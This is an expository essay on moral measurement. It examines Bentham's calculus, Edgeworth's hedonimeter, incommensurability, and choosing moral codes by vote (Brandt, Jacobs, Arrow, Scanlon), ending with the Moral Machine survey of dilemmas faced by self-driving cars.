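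### Bentham's seven circumstances

Jeremy Bentham measured acts by the pleasure and pain they produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham*, he more plausibly found the greatest happiness principle in the work of the Italian law reformer Cesare Beccaria than in that of Hutcheson, whose version he did not know.

In chapter IV of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Bentham says that the value of a pleasure or pain to a single person depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and "propinquity", meaning how soon it will come. To judge an act, we also need its fecundity, the chance that sensations of the same kind will follow, and its purity, the chance that sensations of the opposite kind will not. Bentham notes that these two are strictly properties of the act, not of the pleasure. The seventh factor is extent, the number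 of people the act affects.

To judge an act, Bentham values every pleasure and pain it gives one person, including the later ones, and subtracts the pains from the pleasures. He then does the same for everyone else, adds up the positive balances and the negative ones separately, and compares the two totals.

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to allow an evening concert in a square. It expects 200 people to listen and 60 neighbours to lose sleep. Bentham does not say exactly how to combine the circumstances in his chapter, so the council multiplies intensity by duration, certainty and propinquity, and then adds the later effects.

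| Circumstance | Each listener | Each neighbour | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity, in units per hour | +2 | −3 | Invented |
| Duration, in hours | 2 | 2 | Concert programme |
| Certainty | 0.9 | 0.9 | Rainfall records |
| Propinquity, as a weight | 1 | 1 | Invented |
| Fecundity | 25% chance of 2 more units of pleasure (+0.5) | 60% chance of 6 more units of pain (−3.6) | Invented |
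| Purity | 10% chance of 1 unit of pain (−0.1) | No chance of later pleasure (0) | Invented |
| Balance per person | +4 | −9 | Calculated |
| Extent | 200 | 60 | Ticket sales and a count of nearby bedrooms |
| Total | +800 | −540 | Calculated |

The balance is +260, so the council should allow the concert. But the council invented eleven of the seventeen numbers in the calculation, and the answer depends on them. If the neighbours' distress has an intensity of 6 instead of 3, each of them loses 14.4 units and the balance becomes −64. The council could not tell from its files which intensity is right.

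A vote would avoid this problem by ignoring intensity. If everyone votes for their own comfort, 200 of the 260 people, or 77%, approve of the concert, however badly the neighbours sleep. Bentham's method has an advantage over an approval rating because it at least includes a place for the strength of the neighbours' pain.

Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole procedure before every moral judgement or law. He wanted people to keep it in view, and thought their reasoning would become more exact the more closely it resembled the procedure. That is not always true. A council that carefully counts tickets and hours but leaves out lost sleep, because it has no figure for it, has followed much of the procedure and may still decide worse than one that just talked to the neighbours.

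He also claimed that people already reason this way when they understand their own interests. His example is the price of an estate in land, which depends on how long the buyer will hold it, how certain he is to get it and how soon. But Bentham adds that the intensity of the pleasures the land may bring "is never thought of", because it depends on what each owner does with it, and that the buyer doesn't think about fecundity or purity either. The example therefore supports three of the circumstances and leaves out intensity, the one that could reverse the council's decision.

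### Money as a measure, and Edgeworth's instrument

Bentham knew that pleasure was difficult to quantify. *Bentham on Mensuration* (2013) quotes a manuscript in which he remarks that pleasure, unlike money, has no parts one can number. In another, he proposed using money to measure pleasure anyway. He called it the direct measure of the pleasure of receiving money and the pain of losing it, and the only measure available for other pleasures and pains.

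The council could follow this advice by asking each neighbour how much compensation they would accept for a bad night. The calculation would then use money as a proxy for suffering. If a rich neighbour asks for £90 and a poor one for £30, it would count the rich neighbour's sleep as three times as valuable, though both may have suffered equally. Bentham accepted that this proxy would not work everywhere, since an injury to someone's honour might have no price. He also saw that the same treatment affects people very differently. Taking pen and paper from an imprisoned author takes away his amusement and his living, while most other prisoners would hardly miss them.

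*Bentham on Mensuration* reconstructs Bentham's defence as the claim that morality can be rational only if it weighs consequences, however imperfectly. The defence has some force, because the council has to decide either way, and if it refuses to estimate the neighbours' pain, it may end up treating that pain as zero. If it writes down a 3, the neighbours can at least object that the figure is too low.

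Nearly a century later, the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth aimed to make utilitarianism an exact science, according to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025). He based it on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli produce sensations. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that continuously records the intensity of a person's pleasure as the height of a line on a moving surface. The area under the line between two moments is the quantity of happiness in that period. A utilitarian should maximise the sum of these areas for every sentient being, through all future time.

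The unit of this scale is the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. Edgeworth argued that all such increases must be equal for one person, because if one felt better than another, the person could notice a smaller step within it. He also held that these increases have the same value whoever feels them, but he admitted that he couldn't prove this and offered it as an axiom.

Even a working hedonimeter would not support the axiom. If Ann can distinguish twenty steps between boredom and delight and Ben can distinguish ten, Ann's delight counts twice as much as Ben's under the rule. She may feel twice as much, or they may feel the same and she divides the feeling more finely. The readings would be identical. Edgeworth expected that averaging over many people would offset uncertainty about other people's pleasures, but averaging would not help if the unit undercounted the pleasure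 of everyone like Ben. Surveys of life satisfaction, a modern successor to his project, use people's own ratings instead of a machine and raise the same question of whether one person's 7 equals another's.

If the council had everything Edgeworth wanted, including a guarantee that his unit of pleasure meant the same thing for everyone, it would no longer have to make up the figures in the intensity row. But several of the best-known objections to the calculus would still apply.

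### Better pleasures and real ones

John Stuart Mill agreed with Bentham that only pleasure is good as an end, but argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He held that the pleasures of the intellect, for example, are better in kind than those of the body. In his test, one pleasure has higher quality than another if people who have experienced both would not give it up for any amount of the other, even knowing that it brings more discontent. A hedonimeter that records only how intense a pleasure is would not detect this difference.

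When these judges disagree, Mill follows the majority, so part of his theory depends on an approval rating taken only from people who know both pleasures. He also has a reason to discount the preference of those who sink into the lower pleasure, because he says they have often lost their capacity for the higher one.

G. E. Moore objected that Mill had stopped being a hedonist. If a smaller pleasure can be better than a larger one, something other than the amount of pleasure must make it better, and then pleasure isn't the only good. Someone who only wants a single scale can accept Moore's point and still answer Mill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that one value can outrank any amount of another even when both are measured in numbers. Suppose the first evening of bingo is worth 1 unit, the second ½, the third ¼, and so on. No number of evenings will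 add up to more than 2. If reading a great novel is worth 3, no amount of bingo can replace it, yet both are on one scale. Mill's judges instead threaten Bentham's assumption that each further pleasure of the same kind adds as much value as the last.

Robert Nozick used the experience machine, a thought experiment in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), to argue against the idea that only experiences matter. The machine can give you any experiences you like for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or making friends, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you believe it is all real. If all that mattered were how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse to plug in. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do things, not just experience doing them, and we want contact with reality.

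A hedonist can reply that people refuse for other reasons. They may distrust the machine, worry about their families, or prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status quo bias. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this last explanation in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine by mistake, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. They split roughly evenly when he said nothing about their real lives, but most chose to stay when he told them that in reality they were prisoners. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to plug into a machine.

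These experiments weaken Nozick's argument, since part of people's reluctance to plug in seems to come from a preference for the familiar and from the tank and electrodes. But they give little support to hedonism. About half of De Brigard's students said they would leave a life they knew to be pleasant for a real one they knew nothing about, which is a strange choice for anyone who cares only about pleasure. The results fit people who value both reality and pleasure and will trade some of one for the other. Like any poll, the experiments measure what people prefer, which is at most evidence about what is good.

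Even if Nozick is right, he has shown only that pleasure is the wrong thing to measure, or not the only thing. A more complete calculus could also count contact with reality. Without that, the hedonimeter measures only part of what matters, and a government that maximised its readings would eventually have a reason to build Nozick's experience machines.

### Adding up different people

Bentham held that a community's interest is the sum of its members' interests (quoted on the blog This Is Common Sense). John Rawls attacked this step in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Going to the dentist can be sensible because the same person suffers today and benefits later. Utilitarians, he argued, apply this reasoning to a whole society as if it were one large person, and so fail to take seriously the distinction between persons. The neighbour who is lying awake does not benefit from the listeners' 800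 units.

Edgeworth believed that some people have a greater capacity for happiness than others, and that this capacity increases with evolution. If so, giving more to those who enjoy things most may produce the most total happiness, even when they are already the happiest.

Utilitarians answer that they do take persons seriously, because they count each person's pain and pleasure equally. They add that refusing all trade-offs between people would be much worse, since no town could hold a concert or build a hospital if one neighbour's slight annoyance could never be outweighed. Anyone who allows some trade-offs must decide which ones, and so must compare one person's loss with another's gain.

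The council could also keep a single number but change how it adds, giving extra weight to those who do badly. If it multiplied every neighbour's loss by 1.5, the neighbours' total would be −810 and the concert would narrowly fail. But three more listeners, at 4 units each, would reverse the decision again, and enough listeners could overcome any finite weight. This may not be troubling for something as minor as a noisy evening. Rawls was more concerned with basic liberties, which he thought no gain in other people's welfare could justify taking away. To respect that view, the council would have to exclude certain options before calculating.

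This objection also allows that each person's happiness might be perfectly measurable. It concerns what a good or fair decision does with the measurements.

### Values without a common scale

Other philosophers deny that the numbers exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two things incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

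The same argument applies to moral codes. Suppose code A protects personal liberty very well, code B does more to make people care for one another, and neither seems better overall. Suppose A then improves slightly because its courts become faster. If the two codes had started with equal scores, the improved A would now beat B. If that conclusion seems wrong, then single scores cannot represent how the codes compare.

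Raz also thinks that some values depend on our refusing to compare them. If someone offered you a large sum of money to leave your spouse for a month, you would probably be indignant. In Raz's view, regarding companionship and money as incommensurable is part of having that kind of companionship, so he doesn't think you are indignant because companionship is worth more than the money. He thinks a person who sets a price on it has chosen a different kind of life. Ruth Chang, the main critic of these arguments, objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

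Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall value of two goods often serves no purpose, and that in those cases the comparison has no true answer. If you could save your dying mother only by giving up a friendship, you would think about what you owe your mother and your friend, and would not calculate their total worth. Anderson also thinks it would be pointless to rank every work of art by its value. Chang replies that we sometimes need such comparisons, as when a museum with a burning gallery has to decide which paintings to carry out first. She also denies that two goods need a common ingredient before we can compare them.

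*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) proposes that two things can be "on a par" as well as better, worse or equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo differ too much in their creativity to be exactly equal, but we can still compare them. To show this, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone we can compare with Mozart because he is plainly less creative. A small difference of one kind should not suddenly make comparison impossible, so we can work back up the series and compare Mozart with Michelangelo too. Critics may suspect a trick, since a similar argument "proves" that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains are removed one at a time.

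If Chang is right, we can compare moral codes, but a single score still can't express the result. An idea from Wlodek Rabinowicz helps show this. He holds that two things are on a par when it is reasonable to prefer either one. Suppose code A scores 5 for liberty and 3 for care, code B scores 3 for liberty and 5 for care, and reasonable people may count either value double.

| | Liberty counts double | Care counts double |
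|---|---|---|
| Code A (5, 3) | 13 | 11 |
| Code A, slightly improved (5.1, 3) | 13.2 | 11.1 |
| Code B (3, 5) | 11 | 13 |

The improved version of A beats the original under both weightings, so it is better. Neither version beats B under both, so each is on a par with B. Anyone who publishes only one column has chosen how to weigh liberty and care, and readers cannot see that choice from the score.

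A common reply is that we make these choices anyway. A council that bans the concert gives up the enjoyment of 200 people for the sleep of 60, which implies some rate of exchange between them. But the decision shows only what the council was willing to give up, not that there was a correct rate to discover. Next year's council could reasonably decide the other way. Both decisions can be justified under the economist Amartya Sen's account, which requires only that the chosen option be no worse than any alternative, not that all the options be ranked.

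This freedom can leave a society worse off. Suppose a government with code A switches to B, which is on a par with it, and later switches to a version of A with only 4.9 for liberty and 2.9 for care. That version is also on a par with B, so each switch looks justified, but the society ends up with less liberty and less care than it started with. A single scale would have prevented this. John Broome suggests another safeguard, which is to let the first choice settle the later one unless one is prepared to say that the first choice was wrong.

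### A missing scale or an unreadable one

Raz's example of the two careers has other explanations. The careers may have a definite ranking that we don't know how to find. Broome favours the explanation that "better" is vague. It may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is indeterminate which career is better even though they are not incommensurable.

If ignorance is the explanation, the council's figure is a proxy, and all the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law apply. The council's 3 for the neighbours' distress stands for a real quantity, which may be 6. A better survey could correct the figure, and neighbours could distort it by exaggerating once they learned that the council relied on their answers.

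If there is no single scale, the concert has no true total value for the +260 to estimate, so better instruments can't make the figure more accurate. The council mistakes a choice between reasonable weightings for a measurement, and it owes the neighbours a reason for the weighting it chose. Proxy failure can still occur in the comparisons that do have an answer. A code with less liberty and less care is worse under either weighting, and a government trying to maximise one number could end up with it. This is why Neth's conditions need only a partial ordering.

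It is hard to tell whether we don't know the ranking of two things or they have no ranking, because we hesitate in the same way in both cases. One test is to ask whether more information would end the hesitation. Learning how badly the neighbours sleep might be enough to decide about the concert. Derek Parfit thought that many comparisons of value are inherently imprecise and would remain so even if we knew all the facts. On his view, two people could agree about everything that happens under code A and code B, and there would still be no exact answer to how much better one code is than the other.

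## Choosing a moral code by vote

A society has to live by some moral code, even if there is no exact answer to how much better one code is than another, and a vote looks like a fair way to choose. In a thought experiment, the American philosopher Richard Brandt asked which code people would support if they were fully informed and reasoned well. *Meta-preference Utilitarianism*, by Bob Jacobs, proposes scoring rival versions of utilitarianism by how much people like them and following the one with the highest score. Only Jacobs's method involves counting, and its result depends entirely on the count.

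### Brandt's test

Brandt wanted evidence to be able to answer moral questions, and he thought ordinary moral words were too vague for that. According to Rosati (2005), in *Brandt, R. B. (1910–1997)*, he replaced them with more precise definitions. He called a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he called cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, which needs no therapist, a person vividly and repeatedly pictures all the available information that bears on a desire, at times when it could make a difference. If the desire disappears, it was irrational.

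Brandt allowed no other influence on the person. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains that Brandt ruled out the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced moods, since any of these could bring in somebody's values along with the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, quotes Brandt's requirement that the information consist of what the science of the day accepts, other facts that publicly available evidence supports, and logic. A person living in 1700 could therefore have been fully rational in Brandt's sense and still badly wrong about what causes disease, whereas Firth's ideal observer knows every non-moral fact.

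In *The science of man and wide reflective equilibrium*, Brandt (1990) asks which moral system fully rational people would want for their society if they expected to live in it for a lifetime. Right and wrong then depend on the code that all such people would tend to support. The lifetime condition matters because someone who planned to emigrate next year could support a code that would ruin the country in ten years.

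Brandt expected these people to choose a welfare-maximising code made up of several rules, such as rules against killing and breaking promises. They would judge each code by what would happen if most adults accepted it, including the effort of teaching it, the guilt it causes and the freedom it takes away. Langan's *Recent Philosophical Work in Moral Theory* quotes Brandt's remark that the code must suit the average person's intellect and also "his degree of selfishness, impulsiveness, and so on". Suppose 1,000 people each have an income of 100. A rule that everyone must give away half raises 2,500 if only 5% obey it, while a rule that asks for a tenth raises 6,000 if 60% obey. Rational people would support the second rule, even though the first would do more good if everyone obeyed.

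Rational people might not agree on a moral code. Brandt thought that even selfish rational people would support the basic protections of criminal law, and that benevolent people would extend protection to those who can neither help nor harm them, such as future generations. He argued that a perfectly benevolent rational person would choose the code that maximises welfare. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, calls this argument a tautology, because anyone who already wants to maximise happiness will choose the code that does so. She notes Brandt's admission that cognitive psychotherapy might not make a selfish person benevolent, and argues that exposure to the facts could even make a benevolent person selfish.

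Brandt's defence was that rational people will normally have some benevolent desires, because of how children learn sympathy. This psychological claim could be true, but if full information left seventy people benevolent and thirty selfish, the two groups might support different codes, and Brandt gives no rule for combining their preferences. In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, David Copp avoids this problem by having only one chooser, the society itself. He holds that a code is justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it, given what its members need in order to live together and flourish. This replaces counting votes with working out what the society needs.

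### Jacobs's vote on what to maximise

Utilitarians agree that we should maximise welfare, but they disagree about how to combine different people's welfare. Suppose we could create either 10 people with a welfare of 8 each or 30 people with a welfare of 4 each. The larger population has a higher total (120 against 80) but a lower average (4 against 8). Some utilitarians prefer to maximise the median instead, the welfare of the person in the middle. Jacobs doubts that anything objective can settle this dispute, so he suggests that we "maximize what most people want to maximize".

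Each person scores every method from 0, if it completely violates their preferences, to 1, if it matches them perfectly. Each person also has a second number for how much they care about the question, from 0 for someone with no preference between the methods to 1 for someone whose whole purpose in life is to promote one of them. Jacobs calls this number "ambivalence", although a high number means the opposite. We multiply each person's scores by their second number, add up the results for each method and adopt the method with the highest sum.

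If total utilitarianism gets 70% of the support in the vote and average utilitarianism gets 30%, should we maximise the total all the time or only 70% of the time? Jacobs would hold another vote on that, and on any later problem.

### Counting the same votes differently

We can use Jacobs's procedure for any set of moral codes. Suppose voters are choosing between code A, which is stronger on liberty, and code B, which is stronger on care. Sixty voters mildly prefer A, giving it 0.6 and B 0.4. Forty strongly prefer B, giving it 0.9 and A 0.1. Assume everyone cares equally about the question, so we can ignore the second number.

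| How we count | Code A | Code B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of voters who score the code 0.5 or more | 60% | 40% | A |
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Average score if the sixty exaggerate | 0.64 | 0.36 | A |
| Average score if everyone exaggerates | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |

B's average is (60 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.9) ÷ 100, or 0.60. B has the higher average because the forty care much more about which code they get than the sixty do. Jacobs wants to do what "most people" want, but his method adds up scores, so B would win even though most people prefer A.

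The sixty can reverse this result by giving A a 1 and B a 0. If the forty then exaggerate too, the averages reproduce the majority vote and no longer show how strongly people feel.

Jacobs avoids this problem by imagining that we measure people's underlying preferences, which nobody can exaggerate, instead of handing out ballots. But we would still have to decide how to put different people's preferences on one scale. One natural convention is to give everyone's favourite code a 1 and their least favourite a 0, so that nobody has more influence than anyone else. Under that convention A wins by 0.60 to 0.40, just as it would if everyone had exaggerated. The choice of scale can therefore change the winner even when everyone is honest. The second number could also change the winner, since A would win with the original scores if the forty cared less than 0.375 times as much about the question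 as the sixty did.

### What the voting theorems cover

Two famous theorems that seem to explain these difficulties apply only to choices among three or more options, not to a choice between two codes. With three options, majority voting can go wrong in a new way. Suppose a third of the voters rank three codes in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so whichever code the society adopts, most people would rather have a different one.

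Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), is about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He required such a rule to work for every combination of individual rankings and never to produce a circle like the one above. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's ranking of A and B must also depend only on how individuals rank those two, not on what they think of C. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which the group ranking always follows one particular voter's preferences, meets all these requirements. The theorem doesn't depend on anyone lying, so the difficulty remains even if we know everyone's true preferences.

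Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to average scores because scores contain more information than rankings. If each score has a fixed meaning, adding code C to the ballot doesn't affect the averages for A and B. But this assumes one voter's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is much like the axiom Edgeworth admitted he couldn't prove. It also assumes voters don't change their scores for A and B when C appears. A voter who gives B a 0 because it is the worst code on the ballot may raise it to 0.5 once a worse code is added.

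The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers voting rules that use voters' rankings to pick a single winner when at least three options can win. Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that, under every such rule except a dictatorship, there is some situation in which a voter can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking. The theorem doesn't show how often these situations occur or whether a voter would know she was in one.

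Gibbard's own version also covers score voting, because it applies to any procedure that leads to one of three or more possible outcomes without using chance. Unless one person dictates the outcome, some voter will lack a ballot that is best for her however the others vote. With two codes, every voter in the table has such a ballot under average scoring, which is a 1 for the code she prefers and a 0 for the other. With three codes, a voter who ranks them A, B, C has to guess how the others will vote. If she gives B a 1, she helps to defeat C, but she may also cause A to lose to B.

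### When one objection defeats a majority

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism also judges moral principles by whether people could accept them, but it doesn't add up their views. An act is wrong if it violates principles for general conduct that "no one could reasonably reject" as a basis for informed and unforced agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, we test a principle by comparing individuals' objections one at a time, so many small objections cannot combine to outweigh a large one.

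Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Electrical equipment has fallen on the arm of a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that will last another hour. Viewers voting for their own convenience could outvote Jones by millions to one, and adding up their disappointment might give the same result if there were enough of them. On Scanlon's test, we should rescue Jones now because no viewer has an objection nearly as strong as his. Bertram doubts that the example works as an appeal to widely shared convictions. But even if a poll went against Jones, Scanlon could reply that his test depends on what people could reasonably reject, not on what they do reject.

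This doesn't give every voter a veto. If a principle burdens me, but every alternative would burden someone else more, I can't reasonably object to it. We therefore can't tell from the scores in the table whether code A passes. If one of the forty voters gave A a 0.1 because it would let her landlord evict her while she was dying, and the sixty would lose only a little convenience under B, her objection could defeat that part of A. If all forty dislike A just because it lets their neighbours dress oddly, their low scores may not count against it.

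The philosopher Derek Parfit challenges the idea of ignoring numbers with a case in which Blue and a million other people will all die at 30 unless we help them. We can let Blue live to 70 while the rest still die at 30, or let everyone live to 35. Blue would lose 35 years under the second option, while each of the others would lose only 5 under the first, so comparing objections one by one favours the first option. Parfit finds this conclusion clearly false, and in this case an ordinary vote seems to give the better answer. Some contractualists accept the conclusion, and others would let the million combine their complaints, which makes their theory less distinct from utilitarianism.

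Thomas Nagel worries that there may be no principle that everyone has to accept. A principle about helping the poor might demand more than a rich person could reasonably accept, or offer too little for a starving person to accept. Critics also complain that "reasonably" already contains the moral judgement that the test should produce. Contractualists answer that people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them or how it treats them, and not "because it is wrong". Someone still has to judge which objection is stronger, and they can't tell from a score of 0.1 what the objection is.

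### Who chooses the counting rule?

Jacobs would settle disputes about the vote by holding more votes. Suppose the hundred voters first vote on whether to choose a code by counting approvals (scores of 0.5 or more) or by averaging the scores. They know that counting approvals will select code A and averaging will select code B, so they give each rule the score they gave the code it would select. Sixty voters score approval counting at 0.6 and averaging at 0.4, while the other forty score approval counting at 0.1 and averaging at 0.9.

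If we count this new vote by approvals, counting approvals wins by 60% to 40%. If we count it by averages, averaging wins by 0.60 to 0.40. Each rule selects itself, and a third vote on how to count the second would have the same problem. In 2000, the economist Semih Koray proved a general result for voters who care only about the outcomes that voting rules produce. Among rules that treat the options alike and respect unanimous preferences, only a dictatorship always selects itself over any rival rules. Other rules can still select themselves in some cases, as both do here.

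One reply is that every democracy had to begin with a rule that no one had voted for, and we don't usually consider its later votes worthless. There can also be good arguments for the first rule. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter's change of mind break a tie. His theorem assumes that each vote records only which option a person prefers, or that they have no preference. Someone who thinks the strength of the forty voters' feelings should matter will reject that assumption.

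This reply is enough for a society that already values equality and wants a fair procedure, but not for Jacobs if he wants voting to settle every such question. The argument for the first rule must appeal to some value, such as equality between voters, that does not get its authority from the vote.

### Approval that the code produces

A code could win the vote because the voters learned to like it by growing up under it. If the schools have followed code A for fifty years, the sixty may prefer it only because of their education. Brandt's test seems to deal with this problem, since vivid exposure to the facts would remove approval that depends on false beliefs. Someone who supports keeping outsiders in separate schools because he thinks they carry disease should change his mind when he learns that they don't.

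Approval that doesn't depend on a false belief is harder to remove. Sennett quotes Brandt's admission that some desires resist change because people learned them firmly in early life, and that Brandt's definition counts these desires as rational. Sennett applies this to people who can't stop drinking or overeating, but it also matters for moral education. If a child learns to feel disgust at outsiders early enough, the disgust might persist no matter how many facts the child learns about them.

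How serious this is depends on what a desire's survival in the face of the facts is supposed to prove. Piper's *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes two readings of Brandt's test. On the "democratic" reading, surviving the test is what makes a desire rational. The man who still feels disgust then counts as fully rational, and his support for a code counts as much as anyone's. On the "elite" reading, survival is a sign that the desire was rational on other grounds. We could then call the disgust an error even though it survived, but we would need to explain what those other grounds are.

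A government could also win approval for a bad code by deliberately changing its citizens' preferences. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explores this possibility for preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as much as possible. We can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. Changing the preference is sometimes reasonable. If your teenage daughter wants to be a pop star but sings terribly, and lessons won't help, it may be kind to interest her in painting.

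Zinke then imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and creates very strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, everyone connected to the machine will strongly want that to be true. Preference utilitarianism seems to imply that we should all connect to the machine, which Zinke finds counterintuitive. A similar machine could give any moral code an approval rating of 100%.

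We might try to prevent this by also counting people's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish that nobody interfere with their moral views. But the machine can change those wishes first. If the government holds a vote on the machine after using it, everyone will support what it did. We could instead use only the preferences people had before anyone interfered with them. Zinke considers a similar rule, to satisfy existing preferences where possible and change them only when it isn't. She thinks such a rule would have to be justified by something like respect for people's autonomy, which has no natural place in preference utilitarianism, in which only satisfying preferences matters.

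A voting theory has the same difficulty. It needs a rule for which influences on voters are legitimate, and before we can ask the voters, we have to decide whether to ask them before or after the influence. Their earlier preferences were also shaped by influences, so a rule that protects those preferences may favour whichever code schools taught first.

### People and animals who cannot vote

The electorate leaves out babies, most animals and everyone who will live in the future, although a moral code may affect them more than it affects the voters. Their interests count only to the extent that voters care about them, though Brandt expected rational people to care about future generations. If the sixty voters care nothing about farm animals and the forty care a little, the animals' suffering will affect the count only through the forty's scores.

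Future people cause a problem for Jacobs, because total and average utilitarians disagree about how many people there should be. Suppose that sixty of the hundred people alive today favour maximising the average and forty favour maximising the total. If the society maximises the total, fifty more people will be born, and all of them will be glad of that choice. Counting them, the total wins by 90 to 60. If the society maximises the average, those fifty people will never exist, and the average wins by 60 to 40. Whichever rule the society follows, the resulting population supports it. We can avoid this circularity by counting only people who are alive now, but that excludes everyone who would gain from being born.

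The vote would be more inclusive if the missing voters had representatives. Scanlon suggests that trustees could assess principles on behalf of animals. In an election, we would have to decide how many votes to give the trustee for a country's hens, and with one vote per hen, that trustee might decide every election. Scanlon's test avoids this problem because one sufficiently strong objection is enough to reject a principle. It also handles many cases about future people well. For example, if a power plant would leak radiation in a century, we can ask whether its future victims could reasonably reject a principle that allowed us to build it.

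Utilitarians reply that hurting an animal is wrong because it feels pain, not because a trustee could object on its behalf. Scanlon's test is also difficult to apply when our choice determines who will exist. In Parfit's example, a woman called Mary can have a healthy child if she waits until summer, but she has a sick child in winter because waiting would be slightly inconvenient. The winter child's life is worth living, and he would not have existed if she had waited, so it is hard to see what he could object to. A contractualist may answer that Mary showed too little respect for her future child, whoever that turned out to be.

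### Voters who reject the theory

Jacobs's ballot includes only ways of maximising welfare. Suppose seventy of a hundred voters think that morality is mostly about keeping promises and respecting rights, and give every option a 0. The other thirty score maximising total welfare at 0.8 and maximising average welfare at 0.5. If everyone cares equally, total welfare wins with an average score of 0.24, although most voters reject everything on the ballot. Adding an option such as "don't maximise anything" would be fairer, but utilitarianism could then lose.

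This need not show that utilitarianism is false. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that a true moral theory might tell us to make people believe a different one, for example if people who try to maximise welfare do it badly. A utilitarian who is also a moral realist could accept the result of the vote as a useful policy and still think the voters are mistaken. Jacobs can't easily say this. He turned to voting because he thought nothing objective could settle which version of utilitarianism to follow. If he lets voters' preferences decide between total and average utilitarianism, he needs a reason not to let them decide between utilitarianism and its rivals.

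Brandt is in a better position here, because his test doesn't require anyone to accept utilitarianism in advance. Fully rational people might choose a code that maximised something else, or nothing at all, and he would have to accept their choice. But a voter could reject the test itself and ask whether a code that fully rational people would support is actually right. Brandt would reply that he is offering a clearer replacement for the word "right" and does not claim to report what people already mean by it. Rosati notes that his critics think this rules out important questions by definition, such as whether it is rational to smoke if the desire to smoke persists after considering all the facts.

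### The Moral Machine

Millions of people have taken part in something close to a vote on a moral rule. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed nearly 40 million decisions that people in 233 countries and territories made on a website. In each question, a self-driving car's brakes had failed and the visitor chose between two outcomes. For example, the car might stay on course and kill two elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill a child. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age and sex, their social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. They calculated how much each feature affected the chance that visitors would spare someone.

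The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, though visitors spared criminals less often than dogs. The chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher for young characters than for old ones. Visitors also preferred people of high social status, such as business executives, to people of low status, such as the homeless. This effect was smaller than the effect of age but larger than that of physical fitness.

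The preference for saving high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. This correlation doesn't establish the cause, but we would expect it if people learn from an unequal society to value some lives more than others. If they do, a moral code chosen by their votes would include that inequality in its rules about who dies.

Awad and colleagues did not think governments should simply obey the results. A German ethics commission had already proposed in 2017 that cars should not distinguish between victims by personal features such as age or sex. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow the public in favouring children, still less in favouring executives over homeless people. But they warn that policymakers who ignore age will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. On this view, public approval helps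 predict whether people will accept a rule but does not make the rule right.

Some critics doubted that the answers showed what people approve of. The website's volunteers were disproportionately young, male and well educated, and they had only two choices, both of which killed someone. In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did so for features such as sex and social status. A visitor who saved the executive may therefore have thought that status should not matter.

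In *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019), the philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objected to the website's questions. She argued that they are about what to do in a single crash, while the people who program cars have to choose a policy. Someone forced to pick might save a fit pedestrian over an overweight one and still be horrified by a society where every car ranked pedestrians by weight.

Scanlon's test helps explain what is wrong with the ranking by status. A homeless man can object that the policy treats his poverty as a reason to kill him. The risk of death isn't enough by itself to support his objection, since a car that chose its victim at random would impose the same risk on somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about a principle that distributes burdens by race. The homeless man's objection doesn't depend on how many people share it, and the website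 had no way to record it.

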